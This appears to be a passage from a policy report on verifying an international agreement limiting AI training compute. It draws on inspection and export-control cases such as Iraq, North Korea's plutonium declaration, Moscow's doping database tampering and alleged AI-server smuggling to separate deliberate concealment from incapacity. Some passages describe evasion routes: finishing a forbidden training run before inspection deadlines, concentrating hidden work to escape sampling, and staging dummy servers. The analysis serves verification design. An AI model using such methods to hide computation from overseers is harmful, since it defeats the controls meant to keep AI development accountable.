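Iraq hid a biological weapons programme from United Nations inspectors until 1995, and its obstruction led to four days of American and British bombing in December 1998. Inspectors returned in November 2002 under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. Iraq now opened sites promptly, but it could not document its claim that it had destroyed its anthrax and VX nerve agent in 1991. Many of its scientists would not speak to inspectors alone. The American and British governments took the missing records as a sign of hidden weapons.

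Iraq no longer had the weapons. Charles Duelfer led the American search of Iraq after the invasion, and his 2004 report for the CIA concluded that Saddam Hussein had ordered the secret destruction of undeclared stocks in 1991. Iraq kept few records of the destruction because it wanted to hide that the weapons had ever existed, so in 2003 it had no good way to prove that they were gone.

Duelfer also explained why Saddam acted as if he had banned weapons when he had none. Saddam worried most about Iran. He believed chemical weapons had saved Iraq in their war in the 1980s, and he wanted Iran to keep suspecting that he had them. But he also wanted the United Nations to lift its sanctions, which required convincing everyone else that he had none. He also wanted to keep foreigners away from his palaces because he feared for his own safety. Duelfer judged that Saddam meant to resume weapons work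 once sanctions ended.

Iraq at first refused to account for its weapons, and later could not because it had destroyed them in secret. The same could happen with compute. A government might order a forbidden training run, lose its nerve, and tell the operator to stop the job and wipe the logs. Inspectors who arrive a year later will not be able to tell from the missing logs whether the government abandoned the run or finished it and kept the model.

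Some of Iraq's conduct in early 2003 did suggest that it was not hiding weapons. It dug up fragments of bombs that it claimed to have destroyed in 1991, and gave Blix the names of 83 people who had taken part in destroying chemical weapons. A state that still had such weapons would be less willing to name witnesses who might be caught lying, so the list should have lowered the odds of concealment at least a little. Blix's teams were still following such leads when the war began in March.

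### Sixty days to admit an inspector

A government can penalise obstruction without first determining whether it indicates deliberate concealment. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, did this for end-use checks in October 2022. In these checks, officials from the exporting country visit to confirm that goods are where the buyer said, and with the people the buyer named. According to an official quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024), China's government had not allowed a check in more than two years.

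The new policy, as described in Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, a law firm's note, has two steps:

1. If a check has not happened within 60 days of the request, the bureau starts adding the firm to its Unverified List. The firm's suppliers then lose the use of licence exceptions.
2. If the host government still prevents the check after 60 more days, the bureau starts the process for the Entity List, which requires suppliers to obtain a licence for specified goods.

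The firm bears the consequences of its government's conduct. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) explicitly allows a firm to be listed because of circumstances "outside of its own control". The bureau treats the firm as a risk without claiming that it did anything wrong. Getting off the Entity List is also harder than getting on, because the deciding committee of government departments can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

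More than 130 checks took place in China in the year after the announcement. If a threat to Chinese firms was enough to get checks resumed, China had been unwilling rather than unable to allow them. But The Star's *Senior US official praises China's cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024) dates the improvement from the end of China's coronavirus lockdowns, which came the same winter. Neither explanation quite fits the record, because the October 2022 rule removed nine Chinese firms from the Unverified List after the bureau had managed to verify them. The bureau had listed seven of them only that February, so some cooperation had evidently resumed before the threat and before the lockdowns ended.

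The bureau soon removed another 26 Chinese firms from the Unverified List and moved nine Russian ones to the Entity List for blocking checks for 60 days or more, according to *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*. Since a firm normally leaves the Unverified List by passing verification, many of the Chinese firms were presumably what they had claimed to be. This suggests that China often refused checks for reasons unrelated to the firms. It doesn't show that the remaining firms were legitimate, because the firms most confident of passing may well have pushed hardest for a visit.

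The legal basis for the policy is still in force. A host government's sustained lack of cooperation remains a ground for listing under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, and the rule changes listed in the bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 include no repeal. It is less certain that the 60-day clocks still apply, because they come from a policy memorandum that the bureau can change without amending the regulation. FinIntegrity's *Unverified and Unsure* described them as current practice in November 2024. The bureau's *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls* explains the Unverified List without mentioning a deadline.

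The regulation deals separately with a firm that obstructs on its own, by refusing a check, giving false information or stalling. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) listed an Indian company, AR Sales, partly for "dilatory, evasive, or misleading behavior" that had thwarted checks, but did not blame India's government.

Inspections sometimes go unfinished because of the inspecting agency's own failures. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) looked at 642 checks on goods shipped to China and Hong Kong between fiscal years 2020 and 2024. It found 99 still open in the bureau's tracking system, including 23 that nobody had carried out. The system could not alert staff to overdue checks, and managers learned of the problem from the auditors. The bureau then marked the Chinese buyers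 in those 23 cases for extra scrutiny. An analyst who counted every unfinished check as a refusal would have mistaken the bureau's administrative failures for Chinese obstruction.

### "To the best of its ability"

Under American trade law, the consequences of leaving an investigator's questions unanswered depend on how hard the company tried to answer them. When the Commerce Department investigates whether a foreign company is selling goods in the United States at unfairly low prices, it sends the company a questionnaire. If answers are missing, the department fills the gaps with whatever facts it has. It may choose facts that hurt the company only if the company failed to cooperate "to the best of its ability".

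A federal appeals court explained the phrase in *Nippon Steel v. United States* (2003). The Japanese steelmaker had told the department that it could not provide a factor for converting between two ways of weighing its steel, then supplied one after the deadline. The court held that a company must make the maximum effort it can. The standard does not require perfection, but it does not excuse "inattentiveness, carelessness, or inadequate record keeping". The department does not have to prove intent to deceive, but it must show that a reasonable company would have known to keep the information and that this one either failed to keep it or did not search properly.

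The nine officials might pass such a test for the leased building. If they wrote to the landlord, asked another ministry for a warrant and invited the inspectors in, they did what they could, and each step leaves a document that someone can check. They would do worse on their own files, because registry officials should know that they have to keep a register. The test would also catch tolerated evasion, because a government that knowingly allows evasion is not making its maximum effort.

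The weakness is that outsiders have to estimate what a state was able to do. A company's records and staff are fairly easy to examine, but a government can exaggerate how little it could do.

### The deadlines in the draft superintelligence agreement

Scher and colleagues set much shorter limits than 60 days. Under Article XI of their draft agreement, a state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within 5 days. They took the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows 10 days, and shortened the limit because AI develops quickly. Under Article X, a state must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision by the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body.

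The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The unregistered cluster would pass that limit in about 35 hours at the rate assumed earlier, 8 × 10^18 FLOP a second.

| Time allowed | Duty | FLOP the cluster could perform meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Admit inspectors (draft, Article X) | 7 × 10^23 |
| 36 hours | Acknowledge a complaint (draft, Article XI) | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 5 days | Clarify (draft, Article XI) | 3.5 × 10^24 |
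| 10 days | Clarify (Chemical Weapons Convention) | 7 × 10^24 |
| 60 days | Allow an end-use check (US policy) | 4 × 10^25 |

An operator could complete a forbidden run before its government had to acknowledge the complaint. During the 24 hours before entry, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it, which makes it harder to remove chips. But Article X does not require the operator to stop computing, and these searches will not detect a model sent out over a network.

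A weak but honest state could meet the 36-hour limit if it has one official on call with authority to reply. Meeting the 24-hour limit depends more on legislation than on staff. Inspectors bring their own expertise, but the state needs legal power to make a private landlord open the door, and if it has not passed a law granting that power beforehand, it is unlikely to get a court order in a day. If a state has the law and still misses the deadline, that is fairly good evidence that it did not want the visit.

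The 5-day limit is probably the hardest to meet, although it looks more generous. To explain 20,000 unregistered H100-equivalents, the nine officials would have to trace the lease, find the company that owns the chips and learn what the chips had been running. Many honest registries would fail, so a late or thin answer is weak evidence of intent. Articles X and XI make no allowance for lack of capacity.

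The strongest parties could obstruct an inspection without missing any deadline. The 24 hours begin only after the Executive Council approves the inspection by consensus, and the council's first members are the United States and China. The article does not exclude members from decisions about their own territory, so either country could block an inspection of itself. The inspected state must also approve the individual inspectors, and each party faces at most 20 such inspections a year. A count of missed deadlines would therefore make weak states look more obstructive than powerful ones.

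The draft does not define "clarification", so an answer that the nine officials could manage may qualify. Within five days they could send the landlord's name and a copy of the lease, admit that they do not know how many chips are inside, and ask the inspectors to count them. A government hiding a training run could send the same letter, but it would then have to let the inspectors into the halls.

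## Reporting errors that favour the state that makes them

Inspectors who get into the data halls can compare what they find with what the state declared. They will almost certainly find some discrepancies, because people miscount, copy figures wrongly and file forms late. Honest mistakes should make some declarations too low and others too high. If nearly all of a state's errors favour it, someone may have made them on purpose.

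The sign test measures how surprising such a pattern is, using only the direction of each error. Suppose inspectors find 12 errors in the register of clusters, and 11 of them make the country's stock of chips look smaller than it is. Those 11 favour the state because unlisted chips attract no inspections. If honest errors are as likely to hurt the state as to help it, the 12 errors behave like 12 coin tosses, which have 2^12 = 4,096 equally likely outcomes. All 12 errors favour the state in one of these outcomes, and exactly 11 do in 12 others. The probability that 11 or more errors favour the state is therefore 13/4,096, or about 0.3 percent.

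The 0.3 percent figure is the probability that a state would produce such a record if its errors were honest and equally likely to favour the state or count against it, not the probability that the state is honest. Honest errors often fall more in one direction than the other.

### Careless record-keeping mostly leaves things out

The nine officials in the telecommunications ministry will overlook real buildings much more often than they list imaginary ones. If a landlord fails to file, or a company buys 2,000 more chips and forgets to update its return, the declared total will be too low. Some errors raise the total, such as a landlord and a tenant both reporting the same chips, but these are probably rarer. If 80 percent of innocent errors favour the state, at least 11 out of 12 such errors will do so about 27 percent of the time.

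The next table repeats the calculation for other shares. Its last column gives the likelihood ratio for finding exactly 11 favourable errors, on the assumption that 95 percent of an evader's errors favour it. (Evaders make some real mistakes too.)

| Share of innocent errors that favour the state | Chance of 11 or more out of 12 | Likelihood ratio for exactly 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3% | 116 |
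| 60% | 2% | 20 |
| 70% | 8.5% | 4.8 |
| 80% | 27% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 66% | 0.9 |

If a careless registry's errors split evenly, the pattern would be close to conclusive evidence of concealment. If 80 percent of them favour the state, the evidence is weaker than the ratio of 2 assigned to biased errors in the earlier invented example. At 90 percent, the pattern slightly favours innocence, because the one error that hurt the state is more typical of a careless registry than of an evader. Nobody has measured this share for compute registers, so an analyst who quotes the 0.3 percent figure is assuming a value for the hardest part of the problem.

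The test also requires the errors to be independent. If the ministry's form has no line for leased chips, eleven halls of leased chips missing from its report count as one error.

Technical habits can also bias declarations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of recomputation, in which chips repeat some operations during training to save memory. An operator that leaves out recomputation may declare 10^25 FLOP for a run in which its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. This omission always understates the work, which helps the operator if the rule caps the size of training runs. Under what the paper calls compute accounting, however, operators add up their declared work to show that their chips had no capacity left for a forbidden run. The omission would then leave 5 × 10^24 FLOP unexplained and put an honest operator under suspicion. Analysts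 should therefore decide which direction counts as favourable before they look at the errors, because otherwise they will be able to find a motive for any of them.

### Errors that carelessness does not explain

The sign test works best on errors that are about as likely to go one way as the other. A clerk who swaps two digits is about as likely to turn 12,000 chips into 21,000 as the reverse, and wrong dates can be too early or too late. Suppose that 7 of the 12 discrepancies are missing entries and the other 5 are wrong figures, of which 4 favour the state. If the missing entries are excluded, the probability that at least 4 of the 5 wrong figures would favour the state by chance is 6/32, or about 19 percent. The probability for all 12 discrepancies was 0.3 percent, so without the missing entries the record is very weak evidence of concealment.

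Another check is whether the errors change with the incentives. Suppose the government also sells discounted electricity to data centres according to how many chips they hold. A company that claims the discount for 20,000 chips but reports none to the register is evidently able to count its chips. This is better evidence against the company than against the ministry, which may never have compared the two forms. Even against the company, the evidence is limited, because people take more care over forms that bring them money. Comparing the same form before and after a rule change avoids that problem. If the reports contained both overcounts and undercounts until large clusters became subject to inspection, and only undercounts afterwards, general carelessness is a poor explanation.

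An analyst can also check whether the agency's other registers have similar gaps. Suppose the nine officials also register radio masts, which nobody has much reason to hide. If a fifth of the masts and a fifth of the clusters are missing, the office is probably just bad at keeping registers. If almost every mast is registered, the missing clusters need another explanation. It could still be an innocent one, since officials can see a mast from the road but not a rack of chips. University clusters would make a fairer comparison, since the same staff register them on the same form.

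Omissions and falsifications can also have different effects on monitoring equipment. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) compared a chip's electric current with recordings of its permitted work. He found that incomplete recordings could set off almost constant false alarms, while recordings that had training mixed into them could hide later training without raising any alarm.

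### Declared minus measured

The sign test ignores the size of each error, which nuclear inspectors need to know. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), they rely heavily on simple checks such as counting items, measuring them with tape and tipping cans to test their weight. These checks will catch a missing can, but an operator who takes a little from every can is harder to catch because each shortfall may be smaller than the measuring instrument's error.

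The IAEA therefore adds the differences together. Burr, Krieger and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards*, give the formula for what inspectors call the D statistic:

D = (N/n) × the sum of (declared − measured) over the sampled items

Here N is the number of items in the store, and n is the number that inspectors measure. The formula takes the average difference in the sample and scales it up to the whole store. An operator who has secretly removed material will declare more than is there, which makes D positive. Inspectors raise an alarm if D exceeds about three times its standard error, the typical size that measurement error alone would give it. In the simpler of the two error models that Burr and colleagues discuss, this is:

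standard error of D = N × √(r²/n + s²)

The letter r stands for random error, which varies from item to item, and s for systematic error, which affects every measurement in the same inspection, as a badly calibrated scale would. Measuring more items reduces the contribution of r but not that of s. Burr and colleagues calculate that inspectors need a standard error of about 2.4 kilograms to have a 95 percent chance of noticing that 8 kilograms of plutonium are missing, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

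For compute, the items could be data halls. The operator declares chip-hours (one chip working for one hour), and inspectors estimate the true figure from metered electricity. An operator concealing computation would now declare too few chip-hours, so D would be negative.

Suppose a country has 200 halls with 1,000 H100s each. Running continuously for 30 days, each hall uses 720,000 chip-hours. Inspectors assume that each chip draws one kilowatt, including its share of the cooling. They meter ten halls and find that the declarations are on average 36,000 chip-hours per hall, or 5 percent, below what the electricity use implies. D is then (200/10) × (−360,000), or −7.2 million chip-hours. At the rate assumed earlier for an H100, 7.2 million chip-hours is enough for a training run of about 10^25 FLOP.

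Whether the inspectors should treat such a run as real depends on their measurement error. The next table assumes a random error of 10 percent per hall and a systematic error of 5 percent.

| Halls metered | Standard error, random only | D in standard errors | Standard error, random and systematic | D in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 million | 1.6 | 8.5 million | 0.8 |
| 200 | 1.0 million | 7.1 | 7.3 million | 1.0 |

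Inspectors who metered every hall but left out systematic error would find a gap of seven standard errors and feel sure of a violation, even though the whole gap would disappear if the chips drew 1.05 kilowatts instead of 1. With systematic error included, the gap would have to reach about 22 million chip-hours to trigger an alarm, even with a meter in every hall. An operator could complete a hidden run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a single month without reaching that threshold.

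A 5 percent systematic error may also be optimistic. A few standard meters can measure a whole data centre's electricity use, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that inspectors then have to subtract the electricity used by cooling, ordinary processors and networking, and each subtraction adds error. Measuring individual chips avoids this, but may require altering the servers. Electricity use is an even poorer guide to the number of operations. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that the energy per operation varied about twofold within a single number format, and concluded that power measurements alone only weakly constrain hidden computation. The inspectors' figure can also be biased, as outside estimates of training compute may be, so a one-sided gap isn't always caused by bias in the declaration.

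D also works badly if the operator puts all the hidden work in one place. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic*, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, observes that falsified data make D more variable, because the result depends on which items are sampled. A random sample of ten halls out of 200 has only a 5 percent chance of including the one hall where the hidden work is done.

### North Korea's plutonium declaration, 1992

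North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material in May 1992. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) reports that officials said their laboratory at Yongbyon had separated about 100 grams of plutonium from a few damaged fuel rods. That is too little for even a crude bomb. The officials said the laboratory had separated it in a single campaign, or period of operation, in the spring of 1990.

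Inspectors took samples of the waste and wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where technicians handle purified plutonium. One form of plutonium slowly decays into americium, so the amount of americium shows roughly how long ago the laboratory purified the plutonium. The results pointed to separate purification campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The waste also contained a different mix of plutonium isotopes from the declared plutonium, although both should have come from the same rods. The IAEA also calculated that the reactor had irradiated the fuel more heavily than North Korea claimed, which implied that it had produced more plutonium.

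All three discrepancies favoured North Korea, but that is weak evidence of deliberate concealment. Under a sign test, three independent errors would all favour North Korea by chance one time in eight, and two of these discrepancies came from the same isotope measurements. The content of North Korea's declaration is better evidence. Its officials explicitly said there had been one campaign, and people who ran the plant in three different years are unlikely to have forgotten two of the campaigns.

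North Korea offered innocent explanations. It said waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had not allowed properly for uneven irradiation of the fuel. Some American and IAEA officials thought North Korea's account of how it had run the reactor, if true, could explain a few of the inconsistencies. The glove-box measurements were much harder to explain, and North Korea produced few operating records to support its account.

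North Korea also had technical shortcomings. According to an IAEA official, the plant's staff were willing to sample stored waste but lacked the technical means, and had to improvise to reach the most radioactive material. This explains the clumsy sampling but not the missing campaigns. The staff's willingness should also have made concealment seem slightly less likely, although the staff may not have realised how much the samples would reveal.

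The laboratory evidence showed the direction of the error much more clearly than its size. If the extra plutonium came from a small research reactor, it amounted to a few tens of grams at most. If it came from the larger reactor at Yongbyon, it could have been several kilograms. Nautilus Institute's *The North Korean Plutonium Stock Mid 2005* puts a reasonable upper limit at about 10 kilograms, a hundred times the declared amount. The IAEA hoped to settle the question by inspecting two suspected waste sites, but North Korea kept inspectors out.

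### The Moscow laboratory's data, 2016 to 2019

Unlike the IAEA in North Korea, the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) could check the records it received against an earlier copy. An investigation for WADA had reported in 2016 that Moscow's anti-doping laboratory recorded athletes' positive samples as clean. To bring cases against the athletes, WADA needed the laboratory's database and raw files for 2011 to 2015. WADA (2021) recounts that the Russian authorities refused access for years. In 2018 WADA readmitted the Russian anti-doping agency, RUSADA, on condition that WADA receive authentic data. WADA copied the files in January 2019. By then a whistle-blower had given it a 2015 copy of the database.

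WADA was investigating 298 athletes. Its report, as quoted by TASS, found discrepancies in the database records of 116 of them and missing raw data for another 29. Together, these problems affected 145 athletes, almost half of the group, and 310 samples.

That share doesn't prove that anyone protected the athletes. A disk failure that wiped out half of the laboratory's files would also have affected about half of the suspects. To infer intent from the numbers alone, an analyst would need to know how many files were missing for athletes who weren't suspected. WADA's case rested mainly on how the files had disappeared.

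The Court of Arbitration for Sport reconstructed the changes in *World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020). On 17 December 2018, someone set the system's clock back to November 2015, then created and deleted files under the false date. At least 450 backups were deleted that day, the disk's free space was overwritten with zeros so that nobody could recover earlier traces, and the log entries recording these commands were erased. Another 19,982 files and folders were deleted between 1 and 9 January. On 8 January, someone set the clock back again, to May 2015, and replaced the database with an older version, which then appeared to have been there all along.

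RUSADA blamed the changes on routine operations and an unstable system. The laboratory's system administrator admitted backdating the system and deleting files and log entries, but said he was only keeping it running. He did not appear for cross-examination, reportedly because of severe pneumonia. Neither an unstable system nor a hurried repair is a good reason to erase the record of the repair, although both can cause files to be lost. The arbitrators found the changes "deliberate, sophisticated and brazen", and said WADA had met even the stricter standard of proof that RUSADA wanted.

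WADA's investigators found that some of the changes added fabricated messages to the database. The messages made it look as though Grigory Rodchenkov, the former laboratory director who had exposed the scheme, had been extorting money from athletes, which was the Russian side's explanation of the scandal. Poor record-keeping may explain a missing test result, but it does not explain fabricated messages that support the government's account.

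The timing of earlier deletions also fits concealment. Sports Integrity Initiative (2019) quotes the investigators as finding that a vast number of files disappeared from 12 instrument computers and the main disk between 21 and 25 July 2016. The investigation that found positive samples recorded as clean had delivered its first report on 18 July. The Russian authorities also said the server had constantly used three particular disks, but all the activity on each disk was dated to a single day.

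None of this established that RUSADA had altered anything, and WADA did not argue that it had. Russia's Investigative Committee, a police agency, controlled the laboratory. The arbitrators still held RUSADA responsible, because the rules required it to deliver authentic data regardless of who interfered with it. RUSADA (2021) rejected the findings on manipulation as "flawed and one-sided" but did not appeal. By April 2026, the data and samples retrieved from the laboratory had led to 302 sanctions against 291 athletes, according to Reuters' *Doping-Russian doping investigation hits milestone with over 300 sanctions, says WADA* (2026), so there was extensive doping to conceal.

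WADA got its 2015 copy from a whistle-blower, but a compute agreement could set up a similar check in advance. Operators could send a foreign body a short digital fingerprint of each day's logs without revealing their contents. If anyone later changed the logs, they would no longer match the fingerprint. Inspectors would still have to find out who changed them and why, and the fingerprint would not help if the operator had falsified the logs before sending it.

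## Concealment more skilled than the state's other work

The skill of the tampering at the Moscow laboratory made RUSADA's excuse that the system was unstable harder to believe, because someone who could alter the database so thoroughly could presumably have kept a server running.

The same reasoning applies to a government that says it cannot count chips, license training runs or inspect data centres. If foreign analysts find that it has skilfully hidden a cluster, its failure to do those things begins to look deliberate.

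The inference is strongest when the concealment required the ability that the government claims to lack. Suppose the nine officials in the telecommunications ministry say they have no idea how many chips the unregistered building holds. Inspectors then discover that someone deleted exactly 20,000 chips from the customs records so that recorded imports still match the register. Somebody with access to those records had counted the chips. A disguised power supply is much weaker evidence against the officials' excuse. It shows that someone employed good electrical engineers, whose skills would not help a clerk find out which company leases a data hall.

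An analyst therefore needs to measure how much skill the hiding required and compare it with a baseline, which is how well the same state does comparable work that it has no reason to do badly.

### How much skill the hiding took

How long a secret lasted is a poor measure of skill, because it also depends on how hard anyone looked. A state can keep a cluster off the register for three years without any skill if nobody checks the register.

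It is more useful to ask what the concealment required: money, specialist staff, inside knowledge or official authority. Authority is the best evidence of a state's involvement because private actors can buy the other three. A company can hire engineers and forgers, but normally only officials can change a customs database or issue a genuine permit for a warehouse that does not exist. A bribed clerk might do either, so this evidence sometimes implicates only the clerk.

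### What to compare it with

Customs work on other goods is one possible baseline. If a country's officers regularly catch smuggled cigarettes but never a smuggled server, they may be deliberately ignoring the servers. China's customs officers have cracked down on imports of some Nvidia chips, so they can evidently recognise them. But customs services exist largely to collect duties, and the Information Technology Agreement of 1996 removed duties on computers and most semiconductors among its members. Officers therefore have a financial reason to open a lorry that may contain cigarettes and much less reason to open a crate of servers. Many services also check exports far less than imports. Seizure counts are hard to interpret too, since they can rise because officers have improved or because smuggling has increased.

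Export control ratings assess many countries by a single method. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, ranks 200 countries in its Peddling Peril Index on their treaty commitments, laws, trade monitoring, financing controls and enforcement. A country can earn points for a good law that its border officials aren't trained to apply. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, deals with this problem by grading laws and results separately, and countries tend to score higher on laws. An analyst who used the grade for laws as the baseline would overestimate what many honest governments can do.

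The agency's record on its other duties, such as the ministry's registers of radio masts and university clusters, is probably the best baseline, because the same people do that work with the same budget. Even so, a government decides how strong its agencies are. If it lets tax inspectors but not chip inspectors enter private buildings, the reason may be innocent, because most governments care more about taxes than about chips. But a government could also keep the registry at nine people so that it always has an excuse. A budget cut soon after the state joined the agreement would be more suspicious than a registry that had always been small.

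Another difficulty with the test is that skilled hiding stands out most in a state that does everything else badly, where incapacity is also a more plausible excuse. The analyst then has to explain where the skill came from. A state that does everything else well cannot easily plead incapacity, but skilled hiding is not unusual there, and private firms may be skilled too.

### The reactor at Al Kibar

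Syria began building a secret nuclear reactor at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates in its eastern desert, around 2001. American intelligence officials said in April 2008 that North Korea had helped, and that the design resembled the North Korean plutonium reactor at Yongbyon. The Yongbyon building has a distinctive outline, but the builders at Al Kibar added thin outer walls and a false roof that made the reactor hall look like a plain box. They put part of the structure below ground and buried the pipes that brought cooling water from the river. The site had no conspicuous fences or air defences to suggest that it was important.

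American analysts had suspected for years that the two countries were cooperating on something nuclear. By 2006 they had noticed the building in satellite pictures and thought it odd, but could not tell what it was for. In 2007 they received photographs from inside the building that showed it was a reactor, with the steel lining of the vessel and the tubes for fuel and control rods visible. Journalists have reported, with differing details, that Israeli agents copied the photographs from a Syrian official's computer. If so, Syria disguised the building well enough to puzzle satellite analysts but lost the secret by handling files carelessly.

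Israel bombed the reactor on 6 September 2007. Syria said the target was a military building with no nuclear purpose. It demolished the remains the following month, cleared the debris and put up a new building on the site. IAEA inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and their samples contained particles of processed uranium. Syria suggested the particles came from Israeli bombs, which the agency thought unlikely. Syria then refused a second visit and access to three other sites that might have been connected with the reactor.

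In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared, and in June its board found Syria in noncompliance. Inspectors took samples at the three other sites in 2024. In 2025 the agency reported that samples from one of those sites contained uranium particles from processed material.

The Syrian case is more useful as a warning about baselines than for refuting a claim of incapacity, because Syria never claimed that it had been unable to keep track of the building. Syria's declared programme centred on a small Chinese research reactor of about 30 kilowatts. Outside experts put Al Kibar at roughly 25 megawatts, about 800 times as much. Shortly before the 2008 inspection, Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said the agency had no evidence that Syria had the people for a large nuclear programme. That was a reasonable view of Syria's own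 scientists, but Syria had brought in North Koreans. The low baseline made a secret reactor seem less likely to ElBaradei, whereas an analyst looking for selective competence would have found the same gap suspicious, and both would have needed to know about the North Koreans to explain it.

A state with no serious AI laboratory could likewise bring in a foreign team to build and run a hidden cluster. Its universities and ministries would then be a poor guide to what it could do.

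### Super Micro's dummy servers

Hiding the reactor at Al Kibar required a state, but a company's staff and a few brokers may be able to hide chips on a large scale without one. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a Californian manufacturer of AI servers, with conspiring to send its products to China illegally. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

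Only Sun has admitted anything. On 8 October 2026 he pleaded guilty to four counts of conspiracy, covering export control violations, smuggling, defrauding the United States and obstructing justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026), and Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive calls the company a victim, and the company said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme.

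The details come from the indictment. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* says to treat every fact in it as an allegation. Sun pleaded guilty to four crimes but did not necessarily admit every detail, and the plea does not prove the case against Liaw.

Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, order servers as though for its own use. Super Micro shipped many of them from the United States to Taiwan and on to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The servers contained Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips, which need an American licence for export to China, and nobody involved had one.

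According to the Justice Department, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. News reports often give that figure as the value of the smuggled goods, but the department gives a value for the diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China.

Super Micro's compliance staff became uneasy as the orders grew. They put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

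In August 2025 the compliance team counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Prosecutors say that these were dummies, non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China, and that the defendants set out thousands of them in all. If each dummy stood in for a server with eight chips, which is common for AI servers, the 2,107 dummies represented nearly 17,000 chips, almost as many as the unregistered building held.

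Some of the same dummies allegedly reappeared in December 2025 for an end-use check by the US Commerce Department. The Justice Department says surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker preparing them and using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered the officials' questions, EconoTimes reports.

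Sun has agreed to testify if prosecutors ask him to, so some of this may be tested at a trial. His sentencing is set for September 2027, four months after Liaw's May court date. A witness awaiting his own sentence has a reason to please the prosecution, and Liaw's lawyers will presumably say so.

### Access that looked like skill

David Rybicki, a defence lawyer with no stated role in the case, called the scheme "pretty sophisticated" in an interview for *Supermicro's co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* (Gerut, 2026). Parts of it were expensive and took planning, above all the thousands of replicas. Other parts were crude. The hair dryer was an ordinary household tool, and the men used it in front of cameras.

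If the allegations are true, inside access helped the concealment most. A board member could press his own company to release a shipment, and a manager in Taiwan could influence who carried out the audit. Outsiders would have needed great skill to get the same results, so an analyst who sees only the results will overrate the skill of anyone who had inside help. The audit also made concealment easier because it relied on counting boxes, a check that replicas can pass. Running a computation on a random sample of the servers would have exposed the dummies.

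The case is awkward for the selective-competence test, which would have cast suspicion on the government of the country where Company-1 kept its warehouse. Its border officers had apparently let hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers leave for China, while somebody on its territory had staged a warehouse full of replicas for foreign inspectors, so the state would have looked incompetent at enforcement and very good at hiding. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the New York prosecutors' account, accuses individuals and describes the part that companies played, but does not accuse any government. The alleged motive was to increase sales.

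Super Micro's history would have been a confusing baseline. The company pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting equipment to Iran. Gerut recounts that in 2024, when the alleged scheme was under way, an independent review for the company's board found a reasonable compliance programme and no evidence of export-control evasion. The review examined 11 transactions that a departing auditor had raised, and these may not have included any of Company-1's. Still, if lawyers and forensic accountants with access to the company's files saw nothing wrong, it is hard to infer much from a customs officer's failure to notice.

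Cases in Texas suggest that Super Micro was not unique. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* values the chips that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at $160 million or more. Two other men face related charges. Workers for Fanyue Gong allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts.

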